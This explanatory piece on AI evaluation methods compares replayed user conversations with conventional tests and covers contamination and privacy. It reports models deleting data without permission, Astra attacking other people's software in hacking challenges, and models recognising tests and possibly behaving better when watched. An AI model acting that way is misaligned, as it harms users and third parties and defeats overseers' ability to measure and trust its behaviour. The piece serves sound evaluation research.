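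Tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how much the two approaches' results can differ. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks on both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. It found no case in which either model seemed to be following a broader harmful plan.

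The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, instead gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. The instructions didn't say whether using the internet was allowed. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge, which in this test included trying to get harmful code accepted into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Few employees set tasks like these, so replaying their work probably wouldn't have revealed the behaviour. But 60 in 499 isn't an estimate of how often Astra attacks anyone in normal use.

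The two aims can be combined to some extent. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong, then reweighting the results to correct for it. Suppose, for example, that a failure occurs once in a million conversations, and a classifier can pick out 1% of conversations that contain 90% of the failures. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain 0.1 failures on average, while a sample of the same size from the risky 1% would contain 9. Multiplying that second sample's failure rate by 0.01 gives 0.9 per million, close to the true rate.

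Testing on logged requests only works for failures that existing conversations can provoke. If a new model can do something that no earlier model could, old logs may contain no requests that would lead it to misuse the ability. Someone still has to imagine the situation and write a test for it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are by having GPT-5.2 read complete records of its own work and classify each one as a test or real use. It classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, and OpenAI reports 5.1% for replayed conversations. For conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

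SWE-bench was among the tests that GPT-5.2 recognised. The benchmark's tasks come from issues that people posted on GitHub, although OpenAI describes it as composed mainly of synthetic examples. Taking text from the web is evidently not enough to make a test look real. GPT-5.2's reasoning suggests that it recognised the tests by their format, for example when a question looked like an exam or the instructions called for a file named "solution.py".

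A model may also recognize an evaluation built on logged requests as a test. When GPT-5.2 mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Chatbot Arena logs probably contain many more of these conversations. Williams and colleagues tested only replays of OpenAI's own conversations, so the low recognition rate they found may not apply to WildChat.

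Agents are harder to test realistically because their tools have to respond. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent, so OpenAI uses another model to simulate the tools' responses. It gives this simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to some services. With these resources, a judge mistook simulated work by GPT-5.5 for the real record in 49.5% of comparisons, up from 11.6% without them and close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell them apart.

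The results for GPT-6 Astra were less reassuring. Its simulated work passed for real in 42.6% of comparisons. Its reasoning included the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Those records came from several models, so the simulation may not explain the whole increase. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning included this possibility, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness of the test alone explains Astra's good behavior, although such awareness may not appear in a model's reasoning.

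Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found far more suspicion in its artificial scenarios. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's output expressed it in 50.6% of runs. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in these tests weren't substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. The UK institute's results have a similar complication. The possibility that the surroundings were simulated often came up in Astra's runs, and this may have led it to attack more freely.

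A commenter on the forum announcement points out that models also suspect they are being tested in real use when they encounter tool errors or other surprises, such as a file that has changed since they last read it. Removing every such surprise would make a simulation less realistic.

### Contamination, privacy and age

Tests built from public text are vulnerable to contamination, where a model has seen the questions or answers in training. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 had learned five of seven public datasets well enough to reproduce samples from them. In another study, training models on the practice portions of some benchmarks doubled their scores on those benchmarks but sometimes lowered their scores on others. A rising score may therefore mean only that a model has become better at that test.

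Ni and colleagues try to prevent this by making new versions of MixEval from fresh web queries, which takes less than a minute. Scores were stable across five versions, with a standard deviation of 0.36 points out of 100. They report that when two versions are combined, 85% of the questions are unique, so each version shares about a quarter of its questions with any other. The larger problem is that every version draws on the same 18 public benchmarks. A model trained on all 18 has already been trained on the questions in every possible version, unless new benchmarks are added to the pool.

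Public logs can also overlap with a model's training data. Olmo 3's instruction tuning drew on WildChat, so a WildChat-based test of that model would partly reuse its training data. Contamination probably matters less when the goal is to count misbehaviour, because there are no correct answers to memorise. But a model trained on WildChat's original responses could still imitate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on those prompts, and so look better or worse than it would with new users.

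Recent private conversations are better protected from contamination, but using them raises privacy problems. OpenAI removes identifying information automatically and replays conversations only from users who allow their data to be used to improve its models. It leaves out temporary chats, company accounts and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files, so the forecasts can't cover requests such as explaining an uploaded contract. The actual rates in the study come from the same restricted set, so they show only that the forecasts work for that part of ChatGPT, and nobody outside OpenAI can check them. MixEval avoids these problems because its questions were written for publication.

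Logs also go out of date. In a typical category, a single model's rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week than between models. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to the product, but Williams and colleagues take it as a reason to replay only the most recent conversations. A public log can't be that recent, because its makers need time to collect the conversations, remove private details and release them.

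The assistant's replies in a log also become outdated. In a multi-turn WildChat conversation, a new model has to continue from replies by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, including any mistakes in them. A user who wrote "no, shorter" in 2023 might not have needed to write that to a newer model, and might have gone on to ask for something that isn't in the log.
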